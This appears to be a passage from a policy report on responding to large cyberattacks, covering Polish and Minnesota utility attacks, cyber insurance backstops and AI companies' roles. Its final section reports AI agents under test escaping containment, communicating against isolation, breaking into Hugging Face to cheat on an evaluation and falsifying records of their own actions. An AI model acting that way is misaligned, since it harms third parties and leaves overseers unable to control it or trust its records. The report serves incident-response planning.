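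Planning this way makes sense even if a particular plant turns out to have no intruder, since isolation also helps in an ordinary phone outage. Isolation only partly protects a plant against an intruder who is already inside, because a program left behind to run on a chosen date can still act after the connection is cut and the person abroad can no longer send commands. Plants therefore also have to rebuild their most important controllers from trusted copies.

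CI Fortify is not binding, as the law firm Crowell points out, and many operators are far from meeting it. In an article reposted on longform.social, an executive at the security company Elisity objected that most operators can't even list the outside companies they depend on. Elisity sells tools for dividing networks, but the objection is plausible, and it suggests that operators should list their connections before buying new equipment.

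### The attacks in Poland

Andersen said CI Fortify would also address the methods hackers used in Poland on 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather. They attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, calls the attacks purely destructive.

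The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operators because the hackers wrecked the devices that carried commands and readings. The farms kept generating power, and losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time. At the large heating plant, security software blocked a program meant to erase the company's data.

The hackers also stopped a turbine at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs how they reached the plant. They entered a wind farm through its firewall and took over a mobile router on a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to reach its equipment. Devices on that network could contact one another, so the hackers searched it from 18 December and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password.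 They spent a week studying the plant's network.

On the day of the attack, the hackers stopped the turbine and its water-treatment equipment. Staff restored the controllers from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The repairs began at about 7.30 a.m., while the hackers stayed in the network until after 10. CI Fortify tells operators to expect to recover in this way, with an intruder still inside.

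The repair also destroyed evidence, because resetting the controllers erased their logs. Resetting them was probably still the right choice, because homes needed heat in midwinter. A plant with a spare controller could install the spare and keep the original for investigators.

The plant's managers initially blamed a maintenance contractor and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks. A reporting rule that covered only confirmed attacks might have missed it.

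The hackers reached the heating plant through a private network that its users probably considered safe, so cutting the plant off from the internet would not have kept them out. CERT Polska now advises treating such networks as untrusted and blocking devices on them from contacting one another. The Australian guide also advises treating any link that a phone company provides as untrusted.

CERT Polska blamed the attack on a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos had suspected a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

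### A small water utility at night

In July 2026, hackers carried out a similar attack on more than 30 water systems in Minnesota over two days. In Braham, a city of about 1,700, they shut down the well and treatment plant controls, so residents had only the water in the tower (Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*). Workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump by hand, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran*. Plymouth, a city of 80,000, disconnected equipment that used the mobile network and also switched to manual operation, as SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* (2026) describes.

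Cyberattacks affected water utilities in at least seven states. Some had pressure loss, flooding or boil-water notices, but officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. US intelligence officials thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a firm conclusion (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

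The hackers changed the addresses and passwords of controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, much as the hackers in Poland had done, and they hardly needed AI to do it. CISA urged utilities to take exposed equipment offline, according to *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). AI could bring more such attacks, and Dragos says a hacker has already used an AI model to break into a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico.

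Braham's workers found the fault on a Monday morning. Suppose instead that hackers stop the pump at 11 p.m. in a town with two operators and nobody on duty until 7 a.m. The tower holds 300 cubic metres and is half full. Residents use 10 cubic metres an hour overnight and 50 an hour from 6 a.m.:

At 6 a.m.: 150 − 7 × 10 = 80 cubic metres left

At 7 a.m.: 80 − 50 = 30 cubic metres left

The operator arrives with 36 minutes of water left. If it takes two hours to get the pump running by hand, as in Braham, the tower will run dry. Pressure will drop before then, and low pressure can let dirty water seep into the pipes.

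| Help | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared monitoring centre | Wakes the operator at 11.15 p.m. | Can't work the pump, and its connection could let hackers in |
| Regional responders | Rebuild the damaged controllers | Arrive hours or days later |
| Manual operation | Restarts the pump without the network | Needs a trained person on site |

With a monitoring centre, the operator could arrive at midnight and have the pump running by 2 a.m., with 120 cubic metres left. The centre should receive data through a one-way device, so that hackers who break into the centre can't send commands to all its customers. A simple low-water alarm that calls the operator directly would be a cheap backup.

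If hackers hit 12 utilities on one night and a region has two responders who each need a day per utility, the last repairs will be finished after six days. Manual operation keeps the utilities running until they are repaired.

Manual operation also makes CISA's target of weeks in isolation easier to meet than it sounds. If the town uses 600 cubic metres a day and the pump moves 100 an hour, someone has to run it for six hours a day, or 42 hours a week, perhaps in two daily sessions with the tower supplying the town in between. Staffing the plant day and night would take 168 hours a week, which two people can't cover. Even 42 hours is hard for them once they add water tests and repairs, and the plan could fail if one of them falls ill, so operators from neighbouring towns should train on each other's pumps.

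A small utility should therefore begin by removing its controllers from the open internet and practising with the manual switch, then pay for an alarm. A playbook will fail if it depends on such a utility joining a video call with federal officials at midnight. WaterISAC, the sector's centre for sharing warnings, has around 400 members, but the country has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems. McLaughlin describes volunteers who help rural utilities prepare, and a planned Water Watch Center that would reach these utilities through the technology companies they already use. Jake Braun, a former White House official who helps run the volunteer programme, says charity can't fund the work forever.

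### When the infrastructure itself needs AI

Operators can run systems manually only while someone still knows how. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment in December, warns that AI is becoming essential to power, transport and communications faster than operators are learning to manage the risks. As AI replaces workers, there will be "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene in real time". AI also needs electricity, water and telecommunications, so failures can spread from AI to these services or from them to AI.

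Infrastructure companies already use AI to balance electricity load in real time and to advise staff on decisions, according to OpenMined. If that AI runs in a distant data centre, the last stage of isolation disconnects it just as staff take on extra work. A plant could keep a smaller model on site, but hackers may be able to tamper with that too. The plant also needs a simpler way to operate without AI, and its staff need to practise it. Managers could switch the AI off for a shift every few months and record which tasks staff could no longer do.

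Dependence on AI also complicates the order in which services are restored. A large data centre may use 100 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes, and a grid that is just restarting has little power to spare. If the grid operator needs the data centre's AI to restart the grid, neither can start first. The operator has to be able to restart without it, or run that one program on a small computer with its own generator. ARI (2026), a report from an American advocacy group, applies CISA's criteria for critical infrastructure to AI infrastructure and maps its links with other sectors. That map could help planners find these circular dependencies, but officials would still have to decide which parts of a data centre should get power early. There is a much stronger case for powering a program that controls a city's pumps than one in the same building that writes advertisements.

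AI may also help small utilities that can't afford night staff. With funding from the Pentagon's research agency, Braun's group and Vanderbilt University are working to train AI agents that defend water systems in real time. An agent that spots a changed password at 11 p.m. and wakes the operator would be useful even if it sometimes raised a false alarm. Letting it control the pump is riskier, because a mistake or a successful attack on the agent could stop the water. The town would still need the manual switch and someone who can use it.

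## Who should pay for losses that firms cannot bear?

Companies and their insurers can cover the losses from most cyberattacks. Governments may have to share the losses when one attack hits thousands of companies at once, because insurers don't hold enough money for that and often exclude attacks by foreign states. The United States has no general backstop for cyberattacks, which would be a government promise to cover part of the losses above a set amount. A backstop would pay too slowly to save a small supplier with four weeks of cash, so a playbook needs a faster way to get money to such firms.

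### Four kinds of loss

Suppose an attack stops a factory that builds one machine a day. Each machine sells for $100,000 and uses $60,000 of parts bought from suppliers. The owner has direct costs, such as hiring investigators and replacing computers. The factory also loses $40,000 of output a day, which is the value its own staff and equipment add to the parts. Its suppliers lose $60,000 of orders a day. If the news makes other companies put off buying machinery, the economy also suffers a loss of confidence, which is the hardest of the four losses to measure.

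The economy loses $100,000 of output a day, or less if the factory catches up later or a competitor sells the machine instead. Adding the suppliers' $60,000 in lost sales to the factory's would count the parts twice. The suppliers usually bear that $60,000 themselves because the factory's insurance doesn't pay them.

### From a scenario to a total

Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model an attack on a major payments system. They chose three levels of severity and gave each a probability. For each level, they estimated how far countries' output would fall below a baseline forecast over five years, with larger losses where online shopping and finance matter more. They then added up the losses across countries and averaged the three totals, weighted by probability.

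The average is $3.5 trillion, of which the United States loses $1.1 trillion, according to Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost*. Most of the damage comes in the first year, and the world recovers fully by the third. Lloyd's also gives an expected loss of $140 billion, which is the average loss times the probability that the attack happens at all. The implied probability is therefore:

$140 billion / $3.5 trillion = 4%

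The mildest version costs $2.3 trillion and has a 1 in 30 chance, while the worst costs $16 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Their contributions to the expected loss are:

Mildest: $2.3 trillion / 30 ≈ $77 billion

Worst: $16 trillion / 1,000 = $16 billion

More than half of the expected loss comes from the mildest version, so that version's 1 in 30 probability matters more than the $16 trillion figure. If the probability were 1 in 100, the expected loss would fall to about $86 billion. It is also unclear what period the probability covers. Lloyd's glossary defines it as the chance over five years, but also calls the expected loss the "average annual loss". A 4% chance every year would add up to about 18% over five years.

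The choice of scenario affects the estimate even more. Lloyd's *Extreme cyber-attack could cost as much as Superstorm Sandy* (2017) put the loss from a hacked cloud provider at $53 billion, about 1.5% of the payments figure. The US Government Accountability Office found that estimates for one severe incident ranged from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion, according to Leader's Edge. Lloyd's calls the payments attack an extreme outcome because payment companies mostly run their own software and share few weak points. These estimates are too uncertain to use for setting the size of a rescue fund.

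The payments model also predates the current AI tools. Insurers' reports from 2026 tend to explain how AI could raise losses without estimating by how much. The insurer Coalition expects more fraud and higher premiums (Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*). CyberCube, which builds loss models for insurers, made a grid of six families of AI-related events and eleven types of insurance policy, but left every cell blank for insurers to fill in (Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*). The increase is hard to estimate partly because insurers file most AI losses under other headings. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet it isn't among the top 20 causes in Allianz's claims data (Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*).

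Changing the model's inputs is a rough way to account for AI. If AI doubled the chance of an attack at each of the three severities, the expected loss would double to $280 billion. If it also made each attack 50% more damaging, the expected loss would be $420 billion. But AI also helps defenders find flaws first, and *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements study, leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

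### Scattered attacks and simultaneous ones

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the attacks are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling about $100 million. The number of claims will vary from year to year but almost never exceed 130, so premiums of $130 million would cover them in nearly every year.

Now suppose that all 10,000 clients use the same software, and there is a 1% chance each year that attackers hit everyone through it. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing for decades and then owes $10 billion. It would need 77 years to collect that much from premiums of $130 million a year.

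Insurers call this accumulation risk. Real portfolios fall between the two cases, but clients do share suppliers. Three firms controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024, according to a report by the reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics. The report concludes that private companies cannot carry extreme accumulation (Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*). Swiss Re would benefit if governments took the worst of the risk, but premium figures support the report's conclusion. Cyber insurers worldwide will collect about $16.4 billion in premiums in 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026), and Lloyd's average loss is more than 200 times that.

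Insurers pass on some of their risk by buying insurance of their own, called reinsurance. From 2022 to 2024 they passed on between half and three-quarters of their cyber premiums. Five reinsurers hold 62% of this business, so much of the risk stays concentrated. Investors can also take on some of the risk through bonds that lose value after a catastrophe, but this market is still small.

Few ordinary cyber losses are insured, and insurers' fear of a catastrophe doesn't explain why. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's cyber losses. That figure is uncertain because estimates of total losses range from $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year, but most losses are clearly uninsured. Insurers say they could sell more cover, and prices have fallen for four years in a row, according to Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the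 AI era*. In North America and Europe, 60 to 70% of large companies buy cyber cover, compared with 10 to 20% of small and medium-sized ones. Many owners of these smaller firms find it too expensive or don't know it exists, so a backstop that reimburses insurers wouldn't help them.

### What the policies leave out

Wording varies, but the table shows how a typical cyber policy would treat five events, based on the exclusions that Currat and colleagues describe.

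| What happens to the firm | Does a typical cyber policy pay? |
|---|---|
| Criminals encrypt its computers | Yes, up to the policy's limit |
| Hackers working for a foreign state do the same | Often not |
| Its cloud provider goes down | Only if the firm bought that cover, often for named suppliers |
| An attack on the grid cuts off its power | Usually not |
| Hackers physically damage its machines | Usually not; the firm needs separate cover |

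The damage is the same in the first two rows, so whether an insurer pays a claim can depend on who the attackers worked for. BENS (2024), a group of American business executives that supports a federal backstop, points out that states hide those links on purpose. Lloyd's requires its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks even outside a war, and courts may not yet have tested the wording of those exclusions.

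An older dispute shows how long it can take to settle whether insurers must pay. In 2017, malware called NotPetya, which the US and British governments blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, and its insurers refused to pay, citing the policies' exclusion for acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the last insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. A small parts maker, unlike Merck, could not wait that long for its money.

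The grid exclusion leaves a wider gap. If hackers black out a region, thousands of firms may have no claim because the hackers didn't breach the firms' own computers. Insurers have good reason for the exclusion, since claims from such an event could bankrupt them, but it leaves firms without cover in the kind of emergency that governments write playbooks for.

### Where the backstop proposals stand

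The Treasury and CISA began studying a federal backstop in June 2022. In December 2023 they finished the first phase, on whether a federal response was warranted, and then turned to what form it should take (Federal Insurance Office, 2024). A Treasury official had already announced a "tentative conclusion" that a backstop would cover only catastrophes (Claims Journal, *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2023). In June 2025 RAND found enough reason to explore federal support and proposed collecting incident data first (Livesay, *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*, 2025). There is no sign that a dedicated backstop has followed. In September 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren still listed cyber as unfinished business (Recamara, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*, 2026).

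The closest existing arrangement is the terrorism insurance programme that Congress created after the attacks of September 2001. *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the House passed an extension on 8 December and sent it to the president. Under the 2019 version, the Treasury pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, once losses across the industry pass $200 million. Some of these figures may change, because the House and Senate had earlier passed versions with different thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

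The programme can cover a cyberattack only if the Treasury secretary certifies it as terrorism, which no secretary has done for any attack. Attacks by criminals seeking money would probably not qualify. The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that an earlier House bill would have required the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it had begun the certification process, but a supplier with four weeks of cash could run out before that announcement.

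European schemes have other gaps. Britain's Pool Re, a government-backed reinsurer, has covered cyber terrorism since 2018, but only for physical damage. It would probably not have helped Jaguar Land Rover, even if terrorists had been responsible. German and Dutch schemes also cover cyber terrorism that causes no physical damage. A trigger based on effects, such as insured losses above a set total within a month, would avoid arguments about the attackers' motives.

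Suppose a country adopts such a backstop and an attack costs $10 billion. Firms bear the first $2 billion and insurers the next $3 billion. The state pays 80% of the remaining $5 billion.

| Who pays | $10 billion attack | $20 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' first share | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Insurers | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| The state | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| Uncovered | $1 billion | $3 billion |

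The firms bear any loss that is not covered. The state's share rises from 40% of the smaller loss to 60% of the larger one, so a finance ministry would probably want to cap what the state pays. It would also have to decide what happens when insurers use a policy exclusion to refuse payment. If they withhold their $3 billion after the $10 billion attack, a state that covers 80% of everything above the firms' first share would see its bill rise to $6.4 billion. A state that only reimburses insurers for claims they have paid would owe nothing, and the firms would bear the whole loss.

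A government can wait longer to be repaid than insurers can. It could borrow the $4 billion and recover it from policyholders over ten years, at $400 million a year before interest. That would add roughly 4% to premiums in North America, where policyholders pay about two-thirds of the world's cyber premiums.

### Getting cash to firms quickly

On 21 February 2024, a ransomware attack shut down Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that passes bills from American hospitals, doctors and pharmacies to health insurers. Doctors could still treat patients, but many couldn't get paid. The attack cost UnitedHealth an estimated $2.87 billion that year, far more than the largest cyber policies cover.

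UnitedHealth began offering loans on 1 March and eventually lent providers about $9 billion without interest. Hospitals complained that the first loans were too small and the terms too harsh. On 9 March the agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for older people, offered to advance providers up to 30 days of their usual payments. It paid out about $3.3 billion and deducted the money from later claims. By mid-June it had recovered more than 96%.

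The advances worked well because Medicare already knew what each provider normally billed and could collect repayment automatically. But they met only part of the need. A clinic with monthly costs of $280,000 that usually receives $100,000 a month from Medicare could have covered about 11 days of costs with its advance. The government also makes no regular payments that it could advance to a company that makes car seats.

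| Tool | Speed | Who benefits | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Weeks, unless banks and officials agree terms beforehand | Firms that banks will lend to | Low unless borrowers default |
| Advance payment | Days, once officials approve it | Firms the government already pays | Mostly interest |
| Tax and filing relief | Almost at once | Firms with a tax bill or form due | Interest and some unpaid tax |
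| Standing fund | Days, if the rules already exist | Whoever the rules name | High, if it makes grants |

Loan guarantees, advances and grants differ widely in their cost to the government. If it guaranteed 80% of $1 billion in loans and a tenth of the money were never repaid, it would lose $80 million. Advancing $1 billion for 90 days at 4% interest costs about $10 million, plus $40 million if 4% of the advance is never recovered. Grants of $1 billion cost the full amount.

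But cheap tools leave the firm with a debt. A supplier that borrows £750,000 to survive five idle weeks has to repay it from future profits, and may never get the lost orders back. Grants are better for sound firms that can't carry more debt, but officials need time to identify those firms. The unused British guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover could have reached suppliers only through the carmaker. Central banks can lend to banks within hours, but not to a parts maker, which has no account with them.

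Filing relief is the easiest tool to use on the first day. It gives a firm time but no cash, unless it also postpones a tax payment. A firm with no profit and few staff may owe little tax, so it gains little from paying later.

In 2021, Congress created the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, a standing fund with $100 million over five years. The secretary of homeland security can release money by declaring a significant incident. The fund pays for technical help and new equipment rather than lost income, and its whole budget is 1% of the loss in the $10 billion example. A larger fund could pay suppliers within days if officials had agreed beforehand what proof to accept, but it would tie up money that might sit unused for years.

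### Does rescue make firms careless?

If the state pays for the damage, a firm has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a firm can spend $1 million on security to cut its chance of a $50 million loss from 5% to 2%. The table shows what the firm can expect to pay in total, with and without that spending.

| | Spends $1 million | Spends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | $2.0 million | $2.5 million |
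| State pays 80% of any loss | $1.2 million | $0.5 million |
| State pays 80%, but only if the firm spent the money | $1.2 million | $2.5 million |

Without aid, the firm saves money by investing. Unconditional aid makes it cheaper for the firm to do nothing, even though this raises the total expected damage by $1.5 million. Attaching a condition to the aid restores the incentive to invest. Currat and colleagues recommend tying access to a backstop to strong security standards and leaving insurers with part of the risk. They warn that a rescue funded entirely by the state after the event would weaken the incentive most.

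Making aid conditional on good security works only if the government enforces the condition. When a careless company employs 30,000 people, ministers may rescue it anyway, and managers know that. A government can make its threat to refuse aid more believable by helping workers and suppliers directly while the owners bear more of the loss. Suppliers couldn't have prevented the attack on their customer, so making their aid depend on the customer's security wouldn't improve security.

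A firm can meet every condition for aid and still suffer losses from a flaw that nobody knew about, and AI tools may make this more common. Insurers already ask for measures such as a second login step and good backups, but they often give no discount for security beyond that minimum. Requiring firms to hold insurance before they qualify for aid would exclude most small companies. For them, a protected backup and a second login step would be a fairer test, since both are cheap and officials can check them in advance.

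## What part should AI companies play in the response?

AI companies should stop attackers from using their models, keep the evidence, warn the victims they can identify and give responders fast access to their strongest models. Most of this depends on contracts and goodwill, because US law gives officials few powers to demand it. If a company's own AI agents caused the incident, the company should still do all this, but someone else should lead the investigation.

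### What only they can do

A water utility under attack sees only the intrusion into its own network. If the attacker is using a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, the developer may see the same account attacking forty other networks. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims, who were unlikely to know about one another. Cloud companies can also see which of their rented servers an attacker uses, but they usually know less about what the attacker is trying to do.

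The table shows the position under US law.

| Action | What allows it | Who may ask | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot misuse across customers | The company's terms of use | Anyone can send a tip | The company sees only its own service |
| Suspend an account | The terms of use | Anyone can ask; officials generally need a court order or a specific law to insist | The attacker can open another account or change models |
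| Preserve records | The Stored Communications Act of 1986 | Any government agency | Covers only records that still exist |
| Warn victims | The 2015 information-sharing law, for technical traces | CISA or the FBI can ask | No general duty to warn |
| Give responders priority | A contract or an access programme | The responder applies | The company chooses whom to accept |

Under the 1986 Stored Communications Act, an agency can require a communications or remote computing provider to preserve the records it already has for 90 days, and can renew the request once. Many AI services probably count as such providers, though the law predates them. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and the victim discovers the break-in on day 45, the first two weeks of evidence are gone. Investigators also generally need a warrant to read the contents of communications. The law makes an exception when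 a provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. An attack on a hospital's water supply could qualify, but an attack on a carmaker's invoicing system probably wouldn't.

Suspending an account can cause damage. Suppose an attacker steals the access key of a company that supplies software to 50 hospitals. Closing the supplier's account would stop the attacker but also the hospitals' software, so the AI company should cancel the stolen key and issue a new one. Investigators may also want to watch an attacker for a while to find other victims. A playbook could make immediate suspension the default and let a named FBI official ask for a delay of a few hours, provided nobody's safety is at risk.

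### CISA's AI playbook

CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, after two exercises to test the ideas in it. The playbook invites companies that develop, supply or use AI to report what happened in an incident, when and how they noticed it, which models and systems it affected, what technical traces the attacker left and how they have responded. The sender marks the report with a colour that limits who may see it, from red for named recipients only to clear for everyone. CISA then checks the information, combines it with what it already knows and warns its partners in industry and abroad, normally without naming the victim.

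All of this is voluntary, and the playbook mainly covers incidents that harm AI systems, such as a stolen model or corrupted training data. If an AI agent breaks into an ordinary pump controller, the utility can report it to CISA like any other attack, but the playbook offers little guidance on what the agent's developer should do next. It also doesn't specify who may ask the developer to close an account outside business hours.

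CISA said it would update the playbook from time to time. There is no sign of a later edition, although the agency could have revised it quietly. Companies may also struggle to find the right person to report to. An industry source told Axios in May 2026 that the cuts at CISA had made it harder to know with whom to share threat intelligence (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026).

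### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing is the best-known attempt to give defenders a head start. Anthropic (2026) announced it on 7 April with Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and others, and said that Claude Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The project began with about 50 partners. According to a summary of Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it later added around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications providers. Partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, also according to the summary.

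In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was refusing to release details. Some of that secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic explained that researchers conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to update. A flaw found on the day of the launch could have stayed secret until 6 July.

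That excuse was less convincing by the time VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months. Anthropic said that software makers had fixed 421 of them, but VulnCheck could not make the published lists add up to that number. One list had 70 entries from the main public catalogue of flaws and another had 82. VulnCheck suspected careless record-keeping, possibly by an AI, but still considered AI tools very useful for finding flaws. Dividing 421 by 10,000 would not give a repair rate, because the two figures seem to count different sets of flaws. A government can't tell from either figure whether the project has made its power grid safer.

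OpenAI also restricts its strongest hacking models. It chose a tiered release for GPT-5.4-Cyber, and by late April both OpenAI and Anthropic were arranging access for federal agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

### The June 2026 executive order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, rank them and help distribute patches.

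Second, the order lets developers give the government early access to new models. The NSA's director uses classified capability tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to AI security tools. The order explicitly creates no power to license models or block their release.

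The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, launched in mid-July. The White House (2026) said it had begun to receive and rank flaws but gave no figures, and no results seem to have been published since. It coordinates fixes but can't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), and at the launch officials had not said which agency would run it day to day or how they would protect the data. In August, CISA introduced a tool that helps validate reports and spots duplicates, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

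Removing duplicates sounds dull but could save a lot of time. Suppose eight companies use similar models to scan the same free software library, and each reports the same 50 flaws. If the volunteers who maintain the library need 30 minutes to read each report, the work takes:

Without a clearinghouse: 8 × 50 × 0.5 = 200 hours

With duplicates removed: 50 × 0.5 = 25 hours

The volunteers still have to write 50 patches, and customers have to install them. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government had promised too much, though Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

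Banks have a reason not to report their security flaws. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting them could expose a bank to lawsuits or action by regulators. A central list of unpatched flaws would also be a valuable target for hackers, who broke into several federal agencies in November. Gold Eagle should hold as few details as it can and delete them once a patch is out.

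Neither part of the order is a plan for responding to an attack in progress. Gold Eagle might tell a utility which flaw to fix first, but it doesn't specify which AI company a victim should call or how quickly that company has to answer.

### When the developer is also the source

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous AI agents. The company did not know who was responsible when it reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off, and the models had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

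METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. There was no foreign state or criminal gang to pursue, and according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

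Directive 41 would divide the response among Hugging Face, CISA and the FBI. But OpenAI could switch off the agents and had the records of where they had gone. It later found that they had also got into four accounts on four other online services during the incident, and said it was notifying the services' owners directly. Those owners might never have found out otherwise. The federal government's public role was small. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reported that, according to a White House official, the president's science adviser had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation.

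OpenAI also controlled most of what outsiders learned. Fortune (2026) noted that in late July Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post. OpenAI said it was still investigating and promised a technical report. It had no obvious legal duty to bring in outsiders, but it hosted two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, at its offices for six days and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work.

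The terms of that visit matter as much as the access. OpenAI set the range of dates and could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR said the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its choices about wording and redactions. These terms are reasonable for a study of the agents' behavior but don't work for a study of the company's, and OpenAI's own response was outside the scope. METR therefore couldn't judge how quickly OpenAI noticed the attack or called the victim, which is what the writer of a playbook most needs to know.

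California's law didn't fill the gap. It requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) attributes this to the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

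Arnold and Llerena wrote, and the official spoke, before METR published its findings. METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions and had done so, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That strengthens the case for deception, though the catastrophe test would still be hard to meet. The findings also show the weakness of a rule that depends on such facts, because nobody could have established them within 15 days without the investigation that a report is supposed to start. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring companies to send a brief notice of any unexpected and serious failure, then the details once they have dealt with it. OpenAI now wants California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

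A playbook could handle the next case like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer finds its agent on a network it has no permission to use, or technical traces from a victim match the developer's records |
| At once | The developer's duty officer stops the agents and copies all records to a place they can't reach |
| Within an hour | The developer phones the affected organisations and CISA |
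| Who leads | The victim for its own systems, the FBI for the investigation, CISA for finding and helping other victims |
| Developer's role | Supplies records and engineers; does not set the scope |

The second half of the trigger is for victims like Hugging Face that don't know whose agents are attacking them. CISA could send the traces to every large developer at once and ask each to check its records. Even if they all said no, that would help, because it would suggest the agents run on an open-weight model or one from a company outside the arrangement.

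OpenAI's engineers could do the technical work while the FBI chose the questions and kept its own copy of the evidence. This would address the best argument for leaving the developer in charge, which is that outsiders would take weeks to understand its systems. METR had to rely on AI agents to read much of the material, and it said they were often unreliable. The FBI would need staff who understand AI agents, and it might lose interest in a purely accidental case. An independent accident investigator, like the one that examines plane crashes, might eventually suit such cases better. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

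### Models that nobody can withdraw

AI companies lose all their powers over accounts when the attacker runs an open-weight model. The model's developer can't see what the attacker is doing, and deleting the original files doesn't affect copies already downloaded. A cloud company can close servers the attacker rents from it, but not hardware the attacker owns or has hijacked. Since frameworks such as ARTEX work with many models, an attacker who loses a hosted account may be back within hours. Suspending accounts is still worthwhile, because a few hours' delay can spare many victims when an attack is spreading, but governments shouldn't count on it to end the attack.

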